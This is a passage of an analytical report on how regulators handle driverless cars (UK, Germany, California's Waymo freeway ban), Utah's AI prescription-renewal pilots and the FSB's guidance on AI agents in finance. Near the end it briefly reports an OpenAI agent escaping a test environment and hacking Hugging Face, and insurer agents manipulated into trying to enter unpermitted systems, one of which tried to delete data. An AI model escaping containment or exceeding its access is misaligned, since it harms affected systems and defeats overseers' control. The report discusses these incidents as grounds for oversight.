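If the vehicle signals the user to take over, they must do so within a set period, after which their immunity ends and they are responsible for the driving again. They must be fit to drive throughout, and remain responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts. The duty to take over is still competence-based, but it applies only when the vehicle signals.

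Regulators can fine the companies, order them to fix problems, or suspend or withdraw their authorisation. A company that hides or falsifies safety information may be committing a crime, which matters because officials must rely heavily on what the company knows about its own software. A 2018 law makes the insurer pay for injuries first and then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

Most of this is still a plan. In June 2025 the government announced that it would allow pilot driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027. It began gathering evidence for the safety principles the same month. Those principles will largely determine how demanding the standard is.

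### California's permits, notices and remote assistants

California already has large driverless fleets. Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries paying passengers there in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants the permits and can restrict them. Its original driverless rules required a communication link between each car and a remote operator, according to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018).

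A remote driver controls the car, whereas a remote assistant helps the car drive itself. If a car cannot tell whether a lane is closed, an assistant can look through its cameras and answer a question or suggest a route. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), rules announced in April set training requirements and licensing qualifications for both jobs. Some of the new rules took effect immediately, and the DMV is phasing in others.

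Before carrying the public commercially, a manufacturer must test with a safety driver on board and then without one, covering at least 50,000 miles in each phase for ordinary cars. It must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle and the way the company runs it are safe. The mileage alone proves little, so most of the evidence of safety has to come from the safety case. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, a car exactly as safe as they are would have about an 82% chance of completing 50,000 miles without an injury crash.

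When a driverless car runs a red light, police have no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, California officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer instead, under the procedure described in the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming, then either leaves the notice where the car's registration papers are kept or hands it to a company representative. The manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks the driving as dangerous.

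The DMV then investigates and decides what the manufacturer must fix. If the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, according to The Washington Times (2026). The notice carries no fine, and the motoring site Wheelfront considers it only a partial correction of the old gap. But a fine of a few hundred dollars would hardly affect a large company. Every car in the fleet runs the same software, so one dangerous turn may show how hundreds of other cars would behave. Requiring a repair therefore makes more sense than fining the company for each offence, provided the DMV checks that the repair worked.

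In a statement published by the Deutscher Bundestag, an expert commenting on Germany's 2021 bill pointed out that drivers collect penalty points, may have to retrain and can lose their licence. The expert argued that a neutral body should likewise be able to demand a software update, switch the driving function off or have the permit revoked.

The Californian rules also deal with emergencies, when a driver would normally follow a firefighter's gestures. Companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can send a message marking an area as closed, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving it.

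### Waymo's removal from the freeways

On 5 November 2026 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). On Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV found earlier corrective actions and restrictions had not stopped the cars from entering construction zones.

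MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the ban covers both Waymo's driverless testing permit and its commercial permit. Waymo therefore cannot keep its cars on freeways by classifying the trips as tests. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reports that the restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems.

Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and no cars collided in the Route 101 incidents. It also paused freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was Waymo's second halt to freeway rides that year. Its cars kept carrying passengers on city streets.

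The DMV acted without waiting for an injury, and it limited the ban to the roads where the cars had driven dangerously. A court dealing with a human driver could ban only that person, whereas the DMV could take every driverless Waymo off the state's freeways with one decision. However, the DMV imposed the ban only after repeated incidents, and road workers were at risk in the meantime.

### One construction zone under the three regimes

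Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling at 65 miles an hour at night, and cones ahead close two lanes for roadworks that are not on its map. The table shows who has to act. The UK column describes the Act as it will work once fully in force.

| Moment | Germany | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the taxi arrives | The authority that approved the area can suspend its approval if the road temporarily no longer suits the vehicle | The authorised company must ensure that the taxi can handle roadworks where it is allowed to drive | The manufacturer must cover such hazards in its safety case |
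| The taxi notices the cones but cannot find a way through | The taxi stops safely and suggests a manoeuvre, which the technical supervisor approves or refuses | The licensed operator responds. In a private car, the user in charge would take over if asked | A remote assistant advises the taxi, or someone drives it away |
| The taxi enters the closure without noticing | The supervisor can deactivate it, but need not have been watching | The operator must detect the problem and respond | The company's remote staff or the police may notice, and an officer can issue a notice |
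| Afterwards | The KBA can suspend or revoke the vehicle's approval | The regulator can penalise the company or withdraw its authorisation | The manufacturer forwards any notice, and the DMV can restrict its permit |

Lawmakers plan most thoroughly for the case in the second row, where a qualified person is ready to help and the taxi detects that it needs help. The third row is closer to what happened on Route 101. If a remote assistant needed ten seconds to look at the cameras and understand the scene, the taxi, at 65 miles an hour, would travel about 290 metres in that time, possibly past the people repairing the road.

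A better-qualified assistant would make little difference here. Even Germany's engineer would probably learn of the mistake only after the taxi had passed the cones, because the taxi alerts the supervisor only when it detects that it has reached a limit. The clinic's renewal agent has the same weakness, because it escalates only the problems it detects. The competence that matters most in these cases is that of whoever trained the software to recognise a closed lane and tested whether it could.

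Remote staff could still protect the next car. Cars running identical software may all misread the same cones, which human drivers seldom do, and three Waymos entered the Route 101 closure. After the first incident, a company could automatically bar its whole fleet from that stretch of road until someone competent has reviewed it. That person would have minutes rather than seconds to make a good decision.

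Stopping is not always safe either. A taxi that brakes to a halt in a fast lane may cause a crash. Germany's definition of the minimal-risk state therefore requires the vehicle to stop in the safest possible place, but a narrow stretch of roadworks may have nowhere safe to stop. In the UK, a user in charge who was watching a film may need more time to understand the road than is available, so the company would have to design the vehicle to cope until the user is ready.

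### Meeting a standard and paying for harm

The construction zone also shows why a standard for the machine and a person or company liable for it cannot replace each other. If the taxi drives between the cones and hits nobody, there is no injury to compensate, so liability law provides no remedy. Road workers need a regulator who can act on the dangerous driving itself, as the DMV did.

Suppose a driverless taxi hits a child who runs out from behind a parked van, and even a careful driver could not have stopped in time. The taxi met the standard, so a regulator may have no reason to act against its maker. The child still needs someone to pay for treatment, and in Germany the keeper's insurer would normally do so without anyone having to prove a software fault.

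Each regime backs the machine's agent-directed duty with a human or a company, but that party is easier to find in some regimes than in others. Under the UK Act, a victim's family could look up which company is authorised for the vehicle. In Germany, they might have to deal with a keeper, a supervisor and a manufacturer. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste say that insurers who have paid victims often struggle to recover the money from manufacturers, because software faults are hard to prove. The keeper's strict liability protects the victim from that dispute, but it may also let the manufacturer avoid paying for some of its mistakes.

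### What crash figures can show

Unlike the earlier cases, driverless cars have extensive data comparing how often the machine harms people with how often humans doing the same work do. Waymo analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. If those drivers had four injury crashes per million miles, they would have had about 1,080 over that distance and Waymo's cars about 194, a difference too large to plausibly be due to chance.

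The choice of comparison could explain part of the difference. In an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles, Waymo's researchers used police records of human crashes in the cities where its cars operated. They adjusted the figures for the streets the cars used most and for injury crashes that went unreported. Waymo chose these adjustments, and although they are reasonable, each one changes the result. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared insurance claims instead and also found far fewer for Waymo's cars. That evidence is useful because claims do not depend on police reports, although Waymo's staff helped write that study too.

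The comparison is with ordinary drivers, so it does not directly test the UK's standard of careful and competent drivers. But with a reduction of 82%, even if careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as the comparison group, Waymo's cars would still have 64% fewer than those careful drivers.

Fatal crashes are much rarer, so they take far longer to measure. The research organisation RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was safer than human drivers. The formula is roughly

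miles needed ≈ 3 ÷ deaths per mile,

and RAND used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo has driven nearly that far, but its cars have been involved in fatal crashes, including some that other drivers caused, so it would need many more miles. Its software has also changed repeatedly along the way, and the older miles say less about the version now on the road.

An overall figure can also hide a serious weakness. For example, a car could have 85% fewer injury crashes than humans on city streets but 50% more on freeways, where it does 5% of its driving. If humans crashed equally often on both, the car's total would still be 78% lower. Waymo's published average therefore does not contradict the DMV's decision. The three cars on Route 101 hit nobody, so they would not appear in an injury count.

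Even so, few professions could run a test like this. Cars record every mile, so researchers know how much driving lies behind each crash. Injuries are usually obvious, and police, hospitals and insurers record them for their own purposes. There are also decades of crash records for human drivers on the same roads. The employer with the recruitment agent has no list of good candidates whom its staff wrongly rejected, and a solicitor's clients may never learn that a letter claimed too little interest. Before the clinic could make the same comparison for prescription renewals, someone would have to count how often its doctors get them wrong.

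## Utah's AI prescribing pilots

Utah has begun to measure how often doctors disagree with an AI that renews prescriptions. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs a medical chatbot, to let its AI renew prescriptions, mostly for long-term conditions. The service opened in January 2026. Doctors had to approve every renewal at first, but the agreement lets the company reduce review in stages to a small monthly sample.

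The state legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can relax a rule for one company for a limited time and study what happens, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. In Doctronic's case, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing.

### Which rules the state relaxed

Schedule A of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed despite its title, gives the company 12 months of relief:

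- The AI may send a renewal to a pharmacist, and the Division will not enforce the rules against unlicensed practice.
- The Division will not discipline a doctor whose only role is to be the named prescriber on the AI's renewals and who has no direct contact with the patient.
- The "artificial intelligence technology" must itself meet most of the duties that Utah law places on telehealth providers.

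The last of these is an agent-directed duty, but the AI can satisfy much of it by following a procedure. Following the agreed interview counts as taking a proper medical history, and following the agreed escalation rules counts as meeting the duty to refer patients. The AI would therefore comply even if it omitted a question that the case called for, whereas a human doctor who worked through a checklist could still be at fault for that omission.

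Doctronic bears the consequences if the AI performs poorly. If the company breaches its obligations and cannot present an adequate plan to fix the problem, the agreement lapses and the Division can enforce the ordinary rules again. The office can also end the agreement at any time for any reason.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy emphasises on its *Frequently Asked Questions* page that a licensed doctor's name is on every renewal, and describes the licensing standards for these doctors as "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with Schedule A, which suspends discipline for unprofessional conduct when a doctor only lends a name. The suspension probably does not cover a doctor who reviews a renewal carelessly, since reviewing is more than lending a name. The suspension would matter most once doctors stop reviewing each renewal. The named doctor would then risk less than Garfield's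 solicitor, whom the SRA can still discipline.

Patients keep their right to sue, and companies in the programme must insure themselves against harm caused by the AI or set aside money for it. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, points out that courts have not yet decided whether the company would be responsible in the way a doctor who signs a prescription normally is.

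### A renewal from request to pharmacy

Suppose a patient is running out of lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. Under the agreement, the renewal goes through these steps:

1. Doctronic tells the patient that they are dealing with an AI, how it will use their data and where they can complain.
2. An outside company verifies the patient's identity. The patient photographs the bottle or label, and the AI checks the name and reads the drug and dose.
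3. The AI looks up the patient's prescriptions in Surescripts, an electronic prescription network. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
4. The AI asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent changes in health and any blood tests that were due.
5. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the AI renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they do not, or if they conflict, it escalates the case to a doctor.
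6. The pharmacist sees that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The AI cannot start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and a patient can have only a limited number of renewals before seeing a clinician. The original list had 192 drugs, including antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners.

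Escalation depends largely on what the patient knows. A patient whose kidneys have deteriorated may feel well and answer every question truthfully. The AI must ask whether the patient has had the appropriate blood tests, but the original agreement did not require it to see the results, so it might never escalate the case.

### What the three phases can prove

Schedule B reduces the doctors' role in three phases. The right-hand column shows how much reassurance each phase could provide if the doctors found no serious errors.

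| Phase | What doctors review | Highest serious error rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| One | Every renewal for the first 250 patients, before it reaches the pharmacy | About 1.2% |
| Two | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, afterwards | About 0.24%, counting both phases |
| Three | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number of renewals |

The figures follow the same rule as RAND's mileage estimate for driverless cars. If a fraction p of cases contains a serious error, the probability of finding none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5%, for 95% confidence, gives roughly

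p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

Even if the first phase found no serious errors, the serious error rate could therefore still be 1.2%. At that rate, about 12 of the next 1,000 patients would receive a seriously wrong renewal. In phase two, a doctor would review those renewals only after the AI had sent them. The agreement sets no deadline for this review, so a patient might already have taken the tablets for days or weeks.

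The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the plausible maximum after 250 clean cases doubles to about 2.4%. Spreading 250 patients over 192 drugs also averages little more than one patient per drug. Most of the clean cases could be prescriptions for cholesterol tablets, which would reveal almost nothing about errors with blood thinners.

The state has since dealt with part of this last problem. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, each group of medications now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. If the groups match the nine classes in the original drug list, doctors would have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance. This is a large improvement, though an error rate of 1.2% would still be plausible for each group.

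Phase three is much weaker at finding rare errors. Suppose the AI renews 2,000 prescriptions a month, doctors check 5% of them, and one renewal in 200 is seriously wrong. Ten patients a month would receive a bad renewal, but the doctors' sample of 100 would have about a 39% chance of including one. Doctors would need to check about 600 renewals, which would take six months, to have a 95% chance of seeing an error. By then about 60 patients would have received a bad renewal. Checking 10% of renewals instead would shorten the six months to three.

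Doctronic must also analyse escalated cases every quarter and have a language model review every conversation. The quarterly analysis covers cases the AI flagged as doubtful, so it will not reveal mistakes the AI made without flagging doubt. The language model could catch some of those, unless it is prone to the same errors.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company checks 10% of cases in phase two instead of all of them. That does not match the signed agreement, and the office does not list it among the contract changes. If it were correct, doctors would review about 100 of the 1,000 patients' renewals, and phase two would have the same 39% chance of revealing an error that occurs once in 200.

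### How often doctors agreed with the AI

The evidence before the launch was thin. Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations, co-written by the company's founders. Its AI chose the same leading diagnosis as the clinician in 81% of cases and a matching treatment plan in 99.2%. The study tested how the AI handled new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a drug they already take.

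The state published the first five months of results in May 2026. Both Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. At the published rates, 1,000 requests would divide up like this:

- The AI recommends 720 renewals. The first doctor agrees with 655 and wants more information, such as a test result, for the other 65.
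- A second doctor looks at those 65. In total, at least one doctor accepts 698 of the renewals, and neither accepts the remaining 22 or so.
- The AI escalates 280 cases. Doctors consider 193 of the escalations appropriate and 87 too cautious.

The state's headline figures for recommended renewals are 91% agreement with the first doctor and 97% with at least one of the two doctors. The second figure is biased in the AI's favor, because a second doctor examined only the disagreements. A second doctor might also have objected to a few of the 655 renewals that the first doctor agreed with. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI had failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the reviewer might not have known to ask either.

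None of the disagreements appears to have been dangerous. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who tried to make the system misbehave found potential weaknesses, but the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed.

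The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides for the medical board add that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but it also shows that agreement is a poor measure of error, since competent doctors often differ. An AI that imitates doctors will repeat any mistakes that most of them make. The American College of Physicians argues in a letter to the board's chair that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which should be more informative than the company's reviews.

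Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would avoid some of the 87 unnecessary escalations, but it might also turn some of the 193 appropriate ones into renewals. The agreement does not require doctors to restart their count after such a change, so Doctronic could complete phase one with one version and enter phase two with another that approves more requests. By contrast, a boiler owner who changed a limiter's setting would have to test it again. The office has said it welcomes the system's caution and is in no hurry to reduce it.

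### The medical board asks for a suspension

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned about it only after it was running. They argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, because a doctor may adjust the dose, notice a side effect or a new interaction, or find that the drug no longer works. They warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment could remain on outdated treatment for months or years.

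The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that the pilot was still in phase one, so a doctor was approving every renewal and patients were already receiving the normal standard of care. It reminded the board that its role was only advisory and that its letters should come from public meetings. It also invited the board to examine the results and help assess future proposals.

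That reply reasonably answered the demand for immediate suspension, but not the clinical objection, because it relied on the review that later phases would remove. The Utah Department of Commerce's launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, had a similar problem. In it, the senator who sponsored the law behind such pilots praised the agreement for upholding the principle of "doctor, not device", although in phase three at least 90% of the renewals would go through without routine review by a doctor.

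The two sides also disagreed about who had reviewed the plan. Officials wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed it before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the five AI specialists overseeing the programme included no doctors. The board's chair, family physician Alan Smith, told the newspaper that members had in effect been told "you don't have a say in it". The office and the board have since set up a joint working group, and the board now comments on new proposals.

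### The May memo on records, drugs and liability

Two weeks after refusing to suspend the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed several changes that reflected its critics' concerns. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, considers whether the AI should need access to a patient's health record before renewing a prescription. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but a full record can also show falling kidney function, a new pregnancy, a diagnosis of bipolar disorder or a specialist's decision to stop the drug.

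The office compared three options:

- Option A would require Doctronic to obtain the record, or else to give the patient a free telehealth appointment first.
- Option B would require Doctronic to recommend one or the other, and to record the reason if the patient declined.
- Option C would leave the pilot as it was.

It chose Option B partly to protect access to care. An estimated 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and the pilot might help them most. Option A seems to limit access less than the memo implies, because it would still have admitted anyone who accepted the free appointment.

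The office also argued that existing practice often falls short of Option A. In an emergency, Utah pharmacists can supply up to 30 days of a drug, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients whose records they cannot see, and doctors covering for colleagues approve long queues of requests with limited review. The office conceded in its memo that these comparisons are imperfect, since a local pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. It also acknowledged that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is the pilot's focus.

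The memo replies that the drug list already excludes the drugs for which records matter most, including any that need routine laboratory monitoring. Its own examples undermine this. It illustrates the value of records with kidney tests for people taking metformin, a diabetes drug, and liver tests for people taking statins, but metformin and several statins were on Doctronic's list.

The memo also proposes removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and tightening the conditions for several other drugs. Patients on certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before every refill, see a doctor at about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. The AI would not be allowed to renew short courses of steroids on its own. Patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

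These proposals support the board's complaint that the state should have consulted it sooner. The office's own experts reviewed the list before the launch and removed several drugs, but flecainide stayed on it until after members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns about the list.

The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, in which the company asserted that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. A patient who suffered a stroke after a bad renewal might have had to argue in court that these terms did not apply. The memo proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for claims about renewals.

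Much of this seems to have happened. The office has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and it now bars companies in the programme from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. The state's slides for the board list better access to records, clearer liability terms and clarified procedures for certain drugs among the improvements, but do not show how strict they are.

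### Does every renewal need a doctor?

The argument for the pilot is that people are harmed when they cannot get their medicine. The memo cites estimates that not taking medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and costs $100–300 billion. New patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, while the AI could renew a prescription in minutes.

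Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths. Many people stop taking a drug because of its side effects, or forget to take it. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from trouble getting the drug. His figure includes people who cannot afford it, whom a faster renewal would not help.

The board's argument is strongest for patients who feel well while their condition gets worse. The American College of Physicians also notes that a refill request can be a chance to discover a complication or a need for follow-up. But this assumes that the doctor takes it. The board describes what a renewal should involve, while the memo describes what often happens. A hurried doctor working through a queue may ask fewer questions than the AI.

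Suppose 1,000 patients need a renewal. Fifty would go without their drug for weeks while waiting for a doctor, and 20 need a change of treatment. If the AI escalates 15 of those 20, it keeps the 50 supplied but leaves five on the wrong treatment. A careful doctor would have helped all 20, so whether the AI does more good depends on whether the 50 gaps in treatment would do more harm than the five missed changes. If hurried doctors would have noticed only ten of the 20, the AI both prevents the gaps and catches more of the needed changes.

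These figures are invented because nobody has measured the real ones. The agreement does not include a comparison group, so it will be hard to tell whether patients who use the AI take their medicine more regularly than they would have otherwise. About three months after the launch, the office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, since it had planned to measure most of them in later phases.

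One compromise would be to separate supplying tablets from reassessing the patient. The AI could issue one 30-day renewal to anyone whose answers raised no concern, while the clinic booked any overdue blood test or appointment. The patient would not run out, and a doctor would still look for the slow changes that worry the board. The memo's conditions for blood thinners are close to this.

### The FDA's stance and the end of the first year

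Utah can relax only its own rules, and an AI that renews prescriptions alone would probably not qualify for the federal device exemption. But the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Utah's review phases are therefore the main test of the AI before it acts alone, although the FDA could still intervene.

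Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare. The Philadelphia Inquirer had reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. A doctor approved every AI renewal in the results published so far, so those results cannot show how patients fare without that approval.

The agreement's first 12 months ended in late October 2026. It allows one extension of up to a year, although the office's FAQ page mentions the possibility of two. According to that page, the agreement does not renew automatically, and the office decides whether to continue it. The office does not appear to have announced an extension.

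### Legion, August and Nolla

Utah has since approved other prescribing pilots with narrower tasks or stricter tests. By the time the state made its slides for the medical board, it had about 40 more proposals to evaluate.

| Pilot | What the AI may do | What must happen before doctors stop approving prescriptions in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs | 250 reviewed prescriptions in each medication group, plus the office's approval |
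| Legion Health | Renew psychiatric drugs for stable patients | 250 reviewed requests, with doctors agreeing in more than 98% |
| August AI | Renew existing prescriptions on its own approved list | A first phase in which doctors review every renewal, and agreed benchmarks |
| Nolla Health | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe a first treatment | At least 95% agreement and no missed exclusions, with two doctors approving each prescription |

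Legion is a psychiatry clinic that already employs clinicians. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care* page describes Legion's AI refill service for patients who are stable on drugs for conditions such as anxiety and depression. The AI must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. It cannot renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives.

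Legion's agreement sets numerical pass marks, which Doctronic's original agreement lacked. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the AI in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. That allows at most four disagreements in the first phase and nine in the second. Doctronic's published agreement rate of 91%, or even 97%, would have missed the first target, if Legion counts agreement the same way. But the first phase is an imprecise test because it has only 250 cases. An AI that doctors would disagree with 3% of the time in the long run would have about a 13% chance of passing it.

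Nolla's pilot goes further than the others because no doctor has already diagnosed the patient or chosen the drug. The state approved it on 5 October 2026, with prices starting at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). To make up for the missing doctor, the state limited Nolla to acne, which is rarely dangerous, and to low-risk treatments applied to the skin, such as azelaic acid. The AI may not prescribe pills, and it must refuse or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

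In the first stage, two independent doctors must approve each prescription before the pharmacy receives it. In the next, doctors review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued them. Later, they check at least 10% each month. Two reviewers should catch more errors than one, provided neither assumes the other has looked carefully. Finding no errors would still not prove that the exclusions work, because the AI may have to rely on what patients tell it, and some will not know they are pregnant.

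Utah's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), preserves legal remedies for users who are "physically harmed". Doctronic's agreement is broader and preserves them for any individual harmed by the AI. The office's FAQ page assures patients in all the pilots that they keep their usual remedies, but Nolla's wording might be less helpful to a patient whose loss was purely financial.

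Nolla must also report any severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours, and doctors must then go back to approving every prescription in advance. Doctronic's original agreement requires it to report harm but does not automatically restore advance approval by doctors. An acne patient will usually notice within days if a cream burns their skin, but someone whose blood pressure drug is slowly damaging their kidneys may notice nothing for months. A safeguard that depends on reported harm would protect the blood pressure patient much less than a blood test would.

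## Guidance for firms that deploy agents: financial supervisors, UK regulators and Singapore

Utah negotiates separate terms with each company that wants its AI to prescribe. Financial supervisors could hardly do that for every bank, insurer and broker that wants to use an agent. They mostly hold the deployer responsible under binding rules that are older than agents and rarely mention them. They also publish detailed but voluntary advice on how to set agents up and watch them.

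### The Financial Stability Board's draft

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities and cannot make binding rules. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft of 10 June, describes 12 practices for financial firms. Large firms and critical uses may need stricter versions, and small firms may need only some of the practices.

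According to the draft, human oversight is meaningful only if people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". The EU's AI Act covers ability and authority but has no equivalent requirement for incentives. The FSB suggests rewarding overseers for the quality of their decisions, and investigating anyone who always approves what an agent recommends.

The FSB expects firms to choose a form of oversight that suits the use. A person might approve every decision on health insurance claims, where accuracy matters more than speed. A customer service chatbot might work alone until it detects a frustrated customer. For highly autonomous systems such as agents, the FSB describes a "human-in-command". This person decides how much autonomy the system gets, sets its guardrails and manages its overall impact, which is mainly a configuration duty.

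The draft also lists controls that firms can apply to agents:

- Give each agent its own identifier and only the permissions its task requires.
- Define which actions it may never take and which need a person's approval.
- Have people try to push it outside its limits, and test how it behaves with other agents before and after release.
- Record its intermediate steps, including the tools and data it used, so that staff notice if it starts reading customer records it does not need.
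- For payments, require approval by one or two people above a set value, keep the agent from using payment systems directly, and maintain an audit trail.

Under the draft, firms train staff for the stage of the system's life they are responsible for, and assign monitoring to people who did not design the system. These monitors should be more objective, but they may not know the system's weaknesses, so the designers would have to tell them. Software can do most of the active monitoring, but the firm and its staff remain accountable.

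### What changed in October

The last item on agents in the FSB's June draft advised firms to adapt their human resources controls as they used more agents, "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees". *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (Reuters, 2026) confirms that the FSB removed this advice from the final version of 15 October. The final version instead advises firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

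The comparison with employees has some practical value, because a bank already knows how to give a new employee a login, restrict what they can open and cancel their access when they leave. But managers also rely on employees to understand things nobody has told them. A payments clerk instructed to clear all overdue invoices by Friday knows not to pay the ones the company is disputing. An agent might pay them, because that clears the list. Baum and colleagues drew the same contrast between an agent and a junior doctor.

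The other main change is that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval, and oversee higher-risk uses more intensively. This strengthens the draft, which already recommended approval for high-risk actions and large payments. A risk-based trigger can also catch risks that a limit on value misses. For example, a £200 payment to an account that nobody has used before may be riskier than a £20,000 payment of the usual monthly rent.

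According to Reuters, the FSB strengthened its advice on agents because of feedback on the draft, growing interest among financial firms, and agents' distinct risks and controls. Policymakers had also grown more worried after several incidents, including one in July in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a more ordinary case from the final report, in which a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files.

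葉 (2026), in *全球金融監管緊盯 AI 金融穩定委員會敲定 12 項準則嚴控自主代理風險*, summarises the law firm Skadden's analysis of the FSB's final report. It highlights the principle of "least agency", under which a firm gives an agent only the permissions and access its assigned task requires. The draft had used the security term "least privilege" for much the same idea. Although the practices are voluntary, Skadden expects them to shape what national supervisors look for, because the FSB's members include 71 authorities and central banks from 25 jurisdictions.

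The final report contains little evidence that these practices protect customers. In one case study, a large international bank uses an agentic system that monitors more than 80 million signals a day and drives 75% of its rules against card fraud. The bank's fraud losses in the first half of 2026 were over 20% lower than a year earlier. The drop is encouraging, but the bank may have made other changes, and criminals may have moved to easier targets. The figure also doesn't count customers whose genuine payments the system blocked.

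Supervisors have not settled how much of an agent's work they want people to approve. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in May, executives from the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that keeping overall accountability mattered more than having a human in the loop. Five months later, the FSB asked for clearer triggers for human approval. The two positions are compatible if a person approves only the few actions that meet a trigger and a named manager is accountable for the rest.

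Large banks may already work this way. In its response to the FSB's draft, JPMorgan Chase listed controls such as traceable actions, limited access, escalation for higher-risk actions, circuit breakers and clear human accountability. Almost every item constrains the agent. The bank included accountability for a wrong limit, but not the skills the accountable person would need to set the limit correctly.

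### Named managers in the UK

The UK gives this accountability legal force through the three-part Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other firms the FCA authorises.

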